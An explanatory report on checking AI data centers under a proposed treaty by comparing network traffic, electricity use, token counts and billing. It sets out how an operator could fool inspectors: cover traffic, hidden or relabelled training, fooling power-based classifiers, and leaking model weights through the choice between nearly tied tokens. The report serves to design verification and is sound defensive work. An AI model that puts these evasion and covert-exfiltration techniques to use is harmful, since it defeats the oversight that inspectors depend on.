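# Cross-checking AI cluster network traffic against power, token counts and billing

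## What a false claim of AI serving looks like, and which records could expose it

Cross-checking network traffic is a proposed way to find out what an AI data center is doing. An outside inspector measures the data entering and leaving the building, then compares it with records of the electricity the machines drew, the amount of text the operator reports producing, and the payments customers made over the same period. The method would mainly be used under an international agreement that restricts creating new AI models but allows people to keep using existing ones.

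*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such an agreement. The draft classifies training runs by their total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are roughly single additions or multiplications. It prohibits new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP and so would have been illegal. Existing models may stay in service, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-center chips, about $500,000 for the set in 2025) must be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The inspectors first check whether the chips are running old models or training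 new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the same draft and explains that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could keep serving their existing models.

Such a company would own many chips that are good at both training and serving. If it, or its government, wanted to train anyway, the obvious cover story would be that the chips are busy answering customers. Here, the operator is the party that runs the data center and makes this claim, and the inspector is the outside party that checks it. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier".

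### Training, serving and the traffic they produce

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips read a batch of text, compute a small correction for each weight (the gradient), apply the corrections and repeat with the next batch. Thousands of chips work on the same weights, so they have to keep exchanging gradients. Serving, or inference, uses the weights to answer requests without changing them.

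Models read and write text in tokens, which average about four bytes of English. Answering a request takes two stages. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic circuits busy. In decode, they generate the answer token by token and spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that chips therefore draw more power in prefill than in decode. Training also keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, so an outside observer can easily mistake prefill for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a classifier built by other researchers raised a false alarm on every sample of honestly declared prefill.

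Engineers call traffic that enters or leaves a data center "north-south" and traffic between its machines "east-west". Serving needs a steady flow of north-south traffic, as requests come in and answers go out, but very little traffic between one group of chips and the next. Once the training text is inside, a training run can go on for weeks with almost no north-south traffic, while gradients fill the internal links. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference by grouping chips into pods of perhaps 128 and limiting the links out of each pod to a speed that is fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. They warn that progress in distributed training could defeat the limit.

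### Why traffic is weak evidence by itself

An inspector who watches only the data center's boundary sees how much data passes, when, and between which addresses. The volume is weak evidence of what the cluster is doing, because text takes up little data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots commonly stream an answer one token at a time, and that the packaging adds about 200 bytes to each token, some fifty times the size of the text itself. Even with this packaging, a data center producing a million tokens a second would send out only about 1.6 gigabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100.

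The inspector also cannot read the packets, because they are encrypted when they pass the boundary router, and without the key an encrypted answer looks the same as random bytes. An operator can therefore use ordinary servers to generate cover traffic, which is traffic sent only to make the cluster look as if it were serving users. A cooperating machine at the other end sends requests and discards the replies. Fake tokens cost almost nothing to produce because they don't require the time on expensive chips that real tokens do.

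A secret training run may eventually need to send out the model's weights, and that transfer is easy to miss among other traffic. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each comes to 140 gigabytes, which a single 100-gigabit link carries in about eleven seconds. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device at the boundary that fingerprints all traffic, so that inspectors can later demand the contents and check them against the computation the operator says took place. They say the device guards against smuggling the results out but does not directly prevent the hidden work.

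An operator could also disguise outside measurements other than traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an operator could disguise the power draw or chip utilization of a training run by making it about 20 percent less efficient, a loss that a state could accept. Comparing several records helps because disguising one may leave signs in another. Random bytes sent to imitate serving traffic bring in no revenue, and a training run slowed down to resemble serving still produces no answers that an inspector could ask to see.

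### Three forms of false claim

How well a comparison works depends on what the operator is hiding, and there are three cases to keep apart.

*Added training* is hidden training on spare capacity alongside real serving. For example, a company serves its users on 70 percent of its chips and trains a new model on the 30 percent it reports as idle. Its customers, their payments and their traffic are all genuine, so the evidence has to come from something the training consumed, such as electricity.

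In *replaced training*, a company trains models on chips that it claims are serving users. It might report a billion answers a day that nobody requested, and send random bytes through its links to imitate serving traffic while the chips train. Total electricity use may look normal. Checking for real customers and for answers computed by the declared model could expose the claim, since neither exists.

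*Relabelled training* is model-development work reported as customer serving. For example, a company might have its current model write ten million worked mathematics solutions as training material for a successor, and book the job as a customer's order. This is hard to detect because the job does produce tokens, the power draw is right for the number of tokens, and an inspector who reran a sample would get the recorded output. Only the reported purpose is false, so the relevant evidence is who placed the order, who paid, and what the text was for. Scher's catalog of 28 verification mechanisms includes monitoring the content of AI inference for restricted research, which addresses a closely related problem.

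This division roughly matches the one that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses to organize the whole field. The paper separates checking that declared work happened as declared, which replaced training would fail, from checking that known data centers did no undeclared work, which added training would fail. Relabelled training could pass both checks, at least if the declaration covers only the computation. To catch it, inspectors would have to examine whether the declared work has the properties the rules require, which the paper treats as a separate task. The paper also lists the search for secret data centers, but cross-checking can't help there because inspectors have no traffic records from data centers they haven't found.

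*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a method that compares a chip's electrical signature with reference recordings of declared work. An alarm from this method indicates undeclared work, whereas an alarm from an ordinary classifier indicates training. The method worked when the reference set held every declared workload, but it stopped detecting training when the set also contained recordings of training. An operator could therefore defeat the check by getting forbidden work accepted as a sample of permitted work.

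### The records and the logic of comparing them

Inspectors could set five other kinds of record beside network traffic.

| Record | What it measures | Why it should move with serving traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Energy the machines drew, and when | Reading and generating tokens takes energy |
| Token counts | Text the operator reports reading and generating | Tokens cross the boundary as bytes |
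| Storage and memory activity | Data written to disks and moved in and out of memory | Serving mostly reads fixed weights; training keeps changing and saving them |
| Revenue and bills | Money customers owed and paid | Providers commonly charge by the token |
| Customer accounts | Who sent requests, and when | Each request has a sender |

A cross-check needs two records that are physically or commercially related. Suppose one record reads A, and honest operation turns each unit of A into between k₁ and k₂ units of whatever the other record measures. The other record should then read between k₁A and k₂A. The prediction is a range because hardware varies, software is inefficient and bills arrive late. Inspectors must accept this much mismatch, called the tolerance, because honest operation also produces it.

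A reading outside the range needs an explanation but does not yet prove cheating. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive inspection, to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

The direction of the gap also matters. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a one-sided test for excess electricity use, because hidden work can only add to the energy that declared work needs. With revenue, a shortfall is suspicious, because invented customers leave too little money for the reported volume. A careful cheat would try to stay within the expected range in each case. For electricity, the operator could run the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, keeping the month's total within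 what an honest but inefficient operator might use.

The thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much unexplained chip time could hide a forbidden training run. They calculate that 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization would need two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. A data center with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a complete run would fit in about 4 percent of them. At 100,000 chips, it would fit in 0.4 percent. The operator could also spread the run over several months, so smaller unexplained amounts could add up to a complete run. These figures assume that the unexplained time can be used for training at normal efficiency, which may not be true of scattered idle minutes.

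Narrow tolerances don't help if the same party produces both records. An operator can use a program to generate a million fake requests with token counts and invoices that match perfectly. At least one side of the comparison must be a trusted record, made by equipment or a party that the operator does not control, such as a sealed meter on the power feed or the books of an independent bank. Kimpson and colleagues make this point about the activity counters built into AI chips. Those counters read hardware that the operator controls, whereas a separate meter on the cable does not pass its readings through the operator's chips or software.

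One trusted record is not enough either, because an accurate power reading can accompany a false claim about what the energy was used for. Kimpson and colleagues have to assume that the declared computation ran, since a power meter cannot confirm this, and they leave that question to other methods such as rerunning a sample of the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the same limit for tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors, which can show that their own readings are reliable but not what the chips were computing.

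### Compute accounting in current proposals

Verification researchers call this idea compute accounting. Baker and colleagues define it as comparing sources of compute with declared uses. Inspectors estimate how much computing the data center did, subtract the amount that the declared work explains, and examine the remainder. Scher and Thiergart describe the same argument from the side of the operator, who demonstrates that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

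Baker and colleagues work out three versions. Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from power and other measurements and compare it with the number the declared work requires. They could check hour by hour whether each chip's physical signature matches some declared and verified job. The remaining version counts active chips and uses this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

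Most of the uncertainty comes from utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. An H100 can do about 7×10¹⁸ low-precision operations an hour. Suppose an operator declares 7×10²⁴ operations of serving, and the meters show 4 million active chip-hours. At 25 percent utilization, the declared work accounts for all of those hours. At 50 percent it accounts for only half, and the other 2 million would be enough for seven runs of the prohibited size. Baker and colleagues report that real utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. They propose assuming that operators are efficient and giving honest ones that fall short technical help to catch up. Scher and Thiergart note that permitted training can also take more computation than declared for legitimate reasons. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a declared run of 10²⁵ operations may have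 taken 1.5×10²⁵.

Neither report proposes basing an agreement on this alone. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors combined with rerunning of declared work, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They rank financial audits as only a supplement because companies can forge documents, though potential whistleblowers on the staff make forgery harder. They give the same rank to automatic sorting of workloads into training and serving, which they consider too coarse to complete any of their tasks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, also recommends combining imperfect tools. In one of its schemes, network hardware records cryptographic commitments to all traffic, for later checks in a neutral data center that both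 sides have inspected.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and verification reports. According to its tables, five include reporting of compute use, four include measurement by devices outside the chips, three include rerunning declared work, and two include financial intelligence. Only Scher and Thiergart's report includes all four.

No such regime is in force. The United States for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, under Executive Order 14110, but such reports are declarations that an inspector would have to check. Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-center computation as not verifiable at the time of writing but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware-based verification between states is feasible, with expert estimates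 ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft agreement, say the political will for it does not yet exist.

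## Comparing network traffic with reported token counts

Text that a model reads or writes for an outside customer must enter or leave the data center as bytes. An inspector can measure those bytes, convert them to tokens and compare the total with the operator's reported count. The conversion is approximate, and an operator can easily fake the bytes, as described in the previous section. The comparison is much stronger if the inspector can also randomly sample the traffic and test whether the declared model produced it.

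### From bytes to tokens

At four bytes per token, a 600-token reply takes up about 2.4 kilobytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, assume that compression reduces the text to two bytes per token. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for limiting the traffic of serving racks, triples the size of the text to about 12 bytes per token to allow for encryption, web protocols and retries.

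Streaming one token at a time has a far larger effect. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, counts 228 characters in a sample message that delivers the word "Hello", and rounds this up to 250 bytes. If the provider puts ten tokens in each message instead of one, the figure drops below 30 bytes per token. An inspector who knows the setting can correct for it, but the average number of bytes per token shifts with the mix of customers, because chat users tend to want streaming and bulk customers don't.

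Images further weaken the relation between traffic and token counts. Lucid estimates that an image sent to a model takes 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model reads. A rack reading text at full speed would take in 5 or 6 megabytes a second including packaging, and a rack reading mostly images would take in 30 to 60. Images that a model generates are not text, so a report that counts only tokens needs a separate conversion for them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two small servers while they ran different kinds of model. At one request every two seconds, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and text summaries stayed far below that. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because each clip took so long to compute. Loading a model onto the chips produced a large burst of traffic but no tokens.

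The traffic a conversation generates depends on where its history is stored. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the surrounding software gives it the whole conversation again with each new message. If each of 20 turns adds 300 tokens, the model reads about 63,000 tokens in total, although the conversation is only 6,000 tokens long. All 63,000 cross the boundary if the user's software resends the history every time, but only the new text crosses if the data center stores the history. The operator could truthfully report 63,000 input tokens in both cases, even though the traffic differs about tenfold.

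Providers also save computation through prompt caching, in which they store the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same beginning comes back. Cached tokens still cross the boundary and appear in the token count, but they need much less computation. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reported that a server with eight GPUs (the chips that run AI models) handles about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones. Inspectors would need separate counts for cached and newly processed tokens to tell how busy the chips had been.

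Many models write a long chain of reasoning that the user never sees. When this reasoning is hidden, the number of bytes returned to the user doesn't limit the reported token count. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing AI providers, points out that a provider can overstate the number of hidden tokens without changing the text it returns.

Agents, which are models that call tools such as web search, create both kinds of mismatch. If the tools run inside the data center, the model may read only part of the web pages that cross the boundary, while results from internal tools reach it without crossing. Lucid would require all tools to run outside the serving racks. The model would send out a short instruction, an outside program would carry it out, and the result would come back as a new request. Everything the model reads would then cross the measured link, though the full context would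 cross again at every step. Lucid calls this the most burdensome part of its design for developers.

### A worked site

To show how large these quantities are, this comparison and the later ones use an illustrative data center with 100 racks of 72 GPUs. Each rack generates up to 100,000 output tokens a second, which is Lucid's design estimate for a recent Nvidia rack serving a very large model. The estimate is calculated, not measured, and comes from an appendix that Lucid generated with Anthropic's Claude. It works out at about 1,400 tokens a second per GPU, the same order of magnitude as the 1,850 that DeepSeek reported for older chips and a smaller model.

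The whole site produces 10 million tokens a second, or 8.64×10¹¹ a day. As raw text, this is only about 40 megabytes a second. If an average reply has 600 tokens, the site sends 1.44 billion replies a day.

If the operator moves 30 of the racks to training but keeps reporting 10 million tokens a second, it has to replace the missing 3 million with cover traffic.

| How replies travel | Bytes per token | Traffic of the full site | Cover traffic for 30 percent |
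|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed text | 2 | 20 MB/s | 6 MB/s |
| Plain text | 4 | 40 MB/s | 12 MB/s |
| Text with ordinary packaging | 12 | 120 MB/s | 36 MB/s |
| Streamed, one token per message | 250 | 2,500 MB/s | 750 MB/s |

Even the largest amount of cover traffic is 6 gigabits a second, which a single 100-gigabit link can easily carry. With that cover, the 30 racks could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 32 hours if they train at 40 percent of their peak speed, the rate Lucid assumes.

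An inspector who didn't know how the replies were packaged could read 40 megabytes a second as 20 million compressed tokens or as 160,000 streamed ones. Knowing the packaging narrows this range greatly, but the operator can still pad the traffic to match its reported token count. Checking volume alone would catch only an operator who carelessly claimed far more visible text than the links had carried.

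The reported numbers can still be implausible on their own. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which the average prompt is 5,400 tokens and the average reply is 600. At that ratio, each rack of the worked site would need 900,000 input tokens a second to produce its full output. Lucid estimates that a rack can process at most 450,000. A report of full output with average prompts would therefore be believable only if the cache supplied at least half of the input, and an inspector could ask to see the cache records.

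Lucid uses the conversion to propose capping each rack at one gigabit a second, about twice what the most demanding honest mix needs. The cap serves the same purpose as Scher and Thiergart's limit on the links between pods. Lucid estimates that training a model about ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. However, a rack serving text sends out only 1 or 2 of the 125 megabytes a second the cap allows, which leaves plenty of room for cover traffic. The cap also has no effect on training inside a single rack. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 5.4 terabytes of memory by Lucid's most memory-efficient method. The rack has 13.5 terabytes and would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 40 days. Lucid says its design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller than the current frontier, and the draft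 agreement's threshold is well within that range.

### Committing to the traffic

To check a token count, inspectors need to examine particular tokens. The usual proposal uses a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. For each stretch of traffic, the tap computes a hash, a fingerprint typically 256 bits long. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data with that hash. The inspector receives the hashes immediately, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them.

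A hash that the operator can no longer change is called a commitment. It defeats simple cover traffic because once the tap has hashed a stretch of random bytes, the operator cannot later write a convincing conversation that fits the hash.

Cankaya and colleagues' fingerprinting device, from the previous section, is the most detailed design of this kind. They would place it just behind the point where the data center removes internet encryption, so that it hashes readable text. If some of the traffic is still encrypted there, the operator stores the keys along with the text. To block ways of hiding messages outside the text, the device overwrites the optional fields in packet headers with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

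One of their examples shows how a check would work. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, every packet carries one token, and two replies of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. When the inspector picks that hash, the operator looks it up in an index and brings both prompts to a checking facility. The facility runs the declared model on them, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes the result. If the hashes match, the declared model and prompts produce the text that left the building.

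The storage is affordable. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that keeping a year of streamed replies would take 1,260 petabytes of disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the site. The site in the worked example produces a twentieth as many tokens, so it would need about 63 petabytes, costing about €1.1 million. The taps are also cheap. Cankaya's study of taps estimates that their materials would cost about 0.01 percent as much as a 200,000-GPU data center, even if the outside traffic were 100 times larger than expected.

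Engineers have tested parts of the system on the bench, but nobody has yet built and tested the complete device that Cankaya and colleagues describe. The hardware company Amodo Design reports in *Network Traffic Hashing* that one 32-core server could hash a full 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer. With packets of 512 bytes or less, none of the methods it tried kept up. Tokens streamed one per packet fall in this range, but the site in the worked example would send only about 20 gigabits of them per second.

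### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them, chosen at random. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the worked site, p is 30 percent, so ten checks have a 97 percent chance of catching the operator. The total number of records makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so ten checks work as well on 1.44 billion replies as on 10,000.

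The formula also gives an upper limit on the false share when every check comes back clean. If the false share were 1 percent, 300 random checks would all come back clean only about 5 percent of the time. After 300 clean checks, an inspector can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the false share is no more than about 1 percent.

For the worked site, 1 percent is one rack, which could finish a prohibited run in 40 days, so 300 checks over that period would not be enough. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.1 percent, and at that rate the run would take more than a year. If the inspector made 300 checks every day, an operator who faked 1 percent of the records would face 12,000 checks in 40 days and would almost certainly be caught.

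This only works if every cable passes through a tap, since the inspector would otherwise draw the sample from an incomplete list. The inspector should also sample by token instead of by reply, for example by choosing a token at random and checking the reply that contains it. Otherwise, the operator could put the false 30 percent into a few very large replies, which a random draw of replies would probably miss. Finally, a record that the operator cannot produce has to count as a failure, apart from a small agreed allowance, because a cheating operator could blame every missing record on a broken disk.

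Checking takes little computing. Cankaya's replay study calculates that rerunning 3,200 exchanges of average length takes about 3.8×10¹⁸ operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. One rack of the worked site could do this in about 11 seconds at half its peak speed. Those 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreported 0.1 percent of the records.

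### Replay despite rounding errors

Each check so far has had a clear answer, but ordinary AI software doesn't provide one. A chip rounds the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is processing together. Occasionally the difference changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model gave 80 different replies, even with all deliberate randomness turned off.

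Their method makes replay possible anyway. A model normally picks each token partly at random. The software gives every candidate a score, adds a random number to it and takes the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an inspector with the same seed can generate the same numbers. The inspector feeds the prompt and the recorded reply into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the method measures how far the total for the operator's token falls below the total for the token the copy would have chosen. The gap is zero if the two tokens match and small if there was almost a tie. Text from a different source produces large gaps. The inspector then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

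In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy with its weights rounded to four bits. Filler text or a different model should be much easier to spot. The inspector also saves time, because a model can read a finished reply three to five times faster than it can write one.

The seed shows that the model generated the text. Some other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, but Karvonen and colleagues explain that these show only that the text once passed through the model. An operator could run any text through the model and record fingerprints that match perfectly. For the same reason, the operator should not be free to choose a seed after seeing the text it produces.

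Honest operators would still fail a test that required every token to match. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed 250 honest replies from each of four models. Between 0.4 and 1.75 percent of the tokens came out differently, and between 41 and 87 percent of the replies contained at least one such token. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, so a check may sometimes pass a false record. If each check recognizes a false record with probability d, the chance of catching a cheat in n checks becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. With d at 50 percent, ten checks catch an operator who falsifies 30 percent of records only 80 percent of the time, and the inspector needs 22 checks to reach 97 percent. If just 1 percent of honest replies failed, an honest operator would get through 300 checks without a false alarm only about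 one time in twenty.

It may be possible to remove the noise altogether. In Cankaya's replay experiments, the rounding was almost always repeatable. Two runs agreed in every bit when they used the same type of chip, the same weights, the same division of the model between chips, the same software versions and the same number of simultaneous requests. Only the number of simultaneous requests changes during serving, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a small model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. However, a few compressed models gave different results on each run, and the program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most of today's leading models.

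Exact replay could also expose some undeclared work, because adding undeclared requests to a batch of declared ones can change the rounding of the declared replies. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size had no detectable effect on the processing of inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the average prompt is longer than that. Undeclared work on other chips would not affect the declared replies.

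Developers could instead choose software that always gives the same result. An early version that made results independent of batch size slowed output by about 20 percent, but DeepSeek reports little slowdown from its own version, which it uses in a leading model. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded numbers with whole numbers, so that every machine produces the same bits however the work is divided. An operator would have to serve customers with this software from the start, because a replay in whole numbers would not exactly match a reply computed with rounded ones.

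### Measuring what replay cannot explain

Accepting small mismatches also leaves room for smuggling. If an inspector accepts either of two nearly tied tokens, the operator can choose between them to send one bit of a secret message. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to limit this leakage. All traffic from the operator's machines passes through a device that records commitments to it. The inspector occasionally picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. Better predictions leave less room for results from undeclared work.

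If the replay predicts a token with probability q, the token carries −log₂ q bits that the replay does not explain. This is zero when the replay predicts the token with certainty and one bit when it assigns equal probability to two tokens. If the operator could choose any token freely, each would carry about 17 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that replay with a shared seed reduces this to about 0.1 bits per token.

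At the example site, 0.1 bits per token adds up to a million bits a second, or about 11 gigabytes a day. Smuggling out a 140-gigabyte model this way would take 13 days, compared with under two hours at 17 bits per token. Thirteen days is still short enough to matter, so Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden messages in model output as by far the largest remaining leak in their design. Exact replay would push the number of hidden bits per token toward zero.

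### Protecting the data during a check

Rerunning a conversation requires the conversation and the model's weights. The operator may have promised customers privacy, and a government will not want a rival's inspectors to copy its best model, so only the hashes go to the inspector during normal operation. An optical splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the operator a copy of every bit, so the operator can verify that nothing else is leaving.

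Hashes of very short texts can still reveal the text. A model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a predictable message, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as the best bitcoin-mining hardware could recover sensible phrases of up to about seven tokens within a month. They propose putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing each hash over a hundred packets.

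The ICML paper lists three ways to do the rerun. The operator can run it inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector can run it inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The third is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Such proofs are still very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. Sampling would keep the number of proofs small, but would not make each one faster.

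*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore prefers isolated rooms that let out only an answer in an agreed format, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative for when they mature. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a way to reduce the work. The provider records the values passing between blocks of the model's layers, and the customer uses a protected area of a chip to recompute only some of the blocks. This may suit a company checking its supplier, but rival states would have to trust whoever made the chip, and the system overview assumes they won't.

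Lucid considers all of this too demanding to put into use quickly. Developers would have to redesign their models and the surrounding software to remove any dependence on chance or timing, set chips aside for replay, and agree on rules for access to weights and customer data. Lucid is promoting a competing design, but other sources confirm that replay for inspectors is not ready. Kimpson and colleagues write that no inspector can currently rerun declared work on independent hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no company selling a certificate that ties each output to its input and the model's weights. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a hashing tap, Amodo rated only four of the 17 necessary engineering projects as active.

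The two sides would also have to agree on what a failed check means. Cheating could cause a mismatch, but so could a flipped bit or a fault in the checking software. The system overview proposes testing thoroughly beforehand to learn which errors honest operation produces, then investigating failures in agreed steps until each is found to be either an error or intentional. If the operator can dismiss every failure as a malfunction, random checks lose much of their deterrent effect.

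### What a successful replay leaves open

A successful replay shows that the declared model gives this reply to this prompt, but not that the site ran the calculation as often as the operator says. The same prompt and seed always give the same reply, so an operator could compute one answer and report it many times. Baker and colleagues list this trick, along with designing a model whose outputs a smaller computation can predict. Inspectors could at least stop simple copying by looking for duplicates and requiring a new seed for each request.

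Tokens also differ in how much computation they require, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses. If the operator declares a model with one hundredth of the usual number, the 3 million tokens a second that would have occupied 30 racks need only about a third of one rack. Every reply would pass replay, because the small model did generate it. Inspectors therefore need a separate token count for each model, weighted by the computation each token requires.

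Cankaya and colleagues expect that enough successful checks would also rule out hidden work, because the chips would have had no time for it. That follows only if the declared work uses the site's full capacity, which it doesn't when the operator adds undeclared training. Even a report of 10 million tokens a second leaves capacity for training if the racks are faster than the inspector believes. If each rack can produce 130,000 tokens a second, 77 racks could produce everything the operator claims, leaving 23 for training. Only another record, such as electricity use, could reveal that training.

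Relabelled training would also pass a replay check, because only its stated purpose is false. To expose it, an inspector would have to look at who ordered the text and who paid for it.

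## Comparing electricity used with reported token counts

Replay can't expose training that an operator runs alongside real serving, but the training still uses electricity. Inspectors can put a sealed meter on the power feed, estimate how much energy the reported tokens should have needed, and investigate any excess.

### The energy balance

The energy a site uses over any period has three parts:

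metered energy = energy per operation × declared operations + energy of hidden work + overhead

A model performs roughly two operations per parameter it uses for each token it reads or writes, so inspectors who know the model can estimate the number of operations from a token count. Some of the site's electricity is overhead, which fans, pumps, power converters and idle chips would draw even if the site computed nothing.

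Dividing energy directly by tokens is often simpler than calculating operations first. If each of the 100 racks in the worked site draws an illustrative 120 kilowatts, the site draws 12 megawatts, or about 1.04×10¹² joules a day. Dividing that by 8.64×10¹¹ output tokens gives 1.2 joules per token.

Both the token count and the energy in that division need a definition. The 1.2 joules per output token include the energy used to read the prompts. If prompts are nine times as long as replies, as in the OpenRouter data, counting every token read or written lowers the figure to 0.12 joules. The measured energy depends on where the meter is. If cooling and power conversion took another 3 megawatts, a meter on the building's main cable would give 1.5 joules per output token for the same work. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Energy per token*, warns that figures based on a facility's whole power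 budget are not interchangeable with those measured on the chips alone.

### Measured energy per token

To judge whether 1.2 joules is reasonable, inspectors need to know what honest operators use. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) measured 46 models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam et al., 2026) tested smaller models on the H100 and H200. The table gives some of Chung's results for Qwen 3 and Vellaisamy's for two Llama models. All the results are for the chip's energy alone.

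| Model and chip | Work | Requests at once | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, B200 | Chat | 512 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 32B, B200 | Chat | 128 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 32B, B200 | Problem solving with long reasoning | 128 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 512-token prompts, 128-token replies | 16 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 512-token prompts, 8,192-token replies | 16 | 2.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, H200 | 4,096-token prompts, 10-token replies | 16 | 7.46 |
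| Llama 3.2 1B, H200 | 4,096-token prompts, 512-token replies | 16 | 0.72 |

The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The smallest model has both the highest figure in the table and one of the middling ones, so size is a poor guide when working conditions differ. Size matters more under matched conditions. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that energy per token rose 7.3 times between Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use less energy than ordinary models of similar size. In Chung's tests, one with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary model with 32 billion.

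Batch size, the number of requests a chip works on together, often has a larger effect. During decode, the chip reads the model's weights from memory at every step, whether it is writing one reply or a hundred, so a larger batch spreads the energy used for that read over more tokens. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could reduce energy per token by a factor of three to five. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a much larger saving, in a comparison that started from a single request. Going from one request to 64 on an H100 cut energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47.

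The lengths of prompts and replies matter because part of a request's energy is fixed. Vellaisamy and colleagues write the energy of a batch as

energy = fixed energy + number of output steps × energy per step

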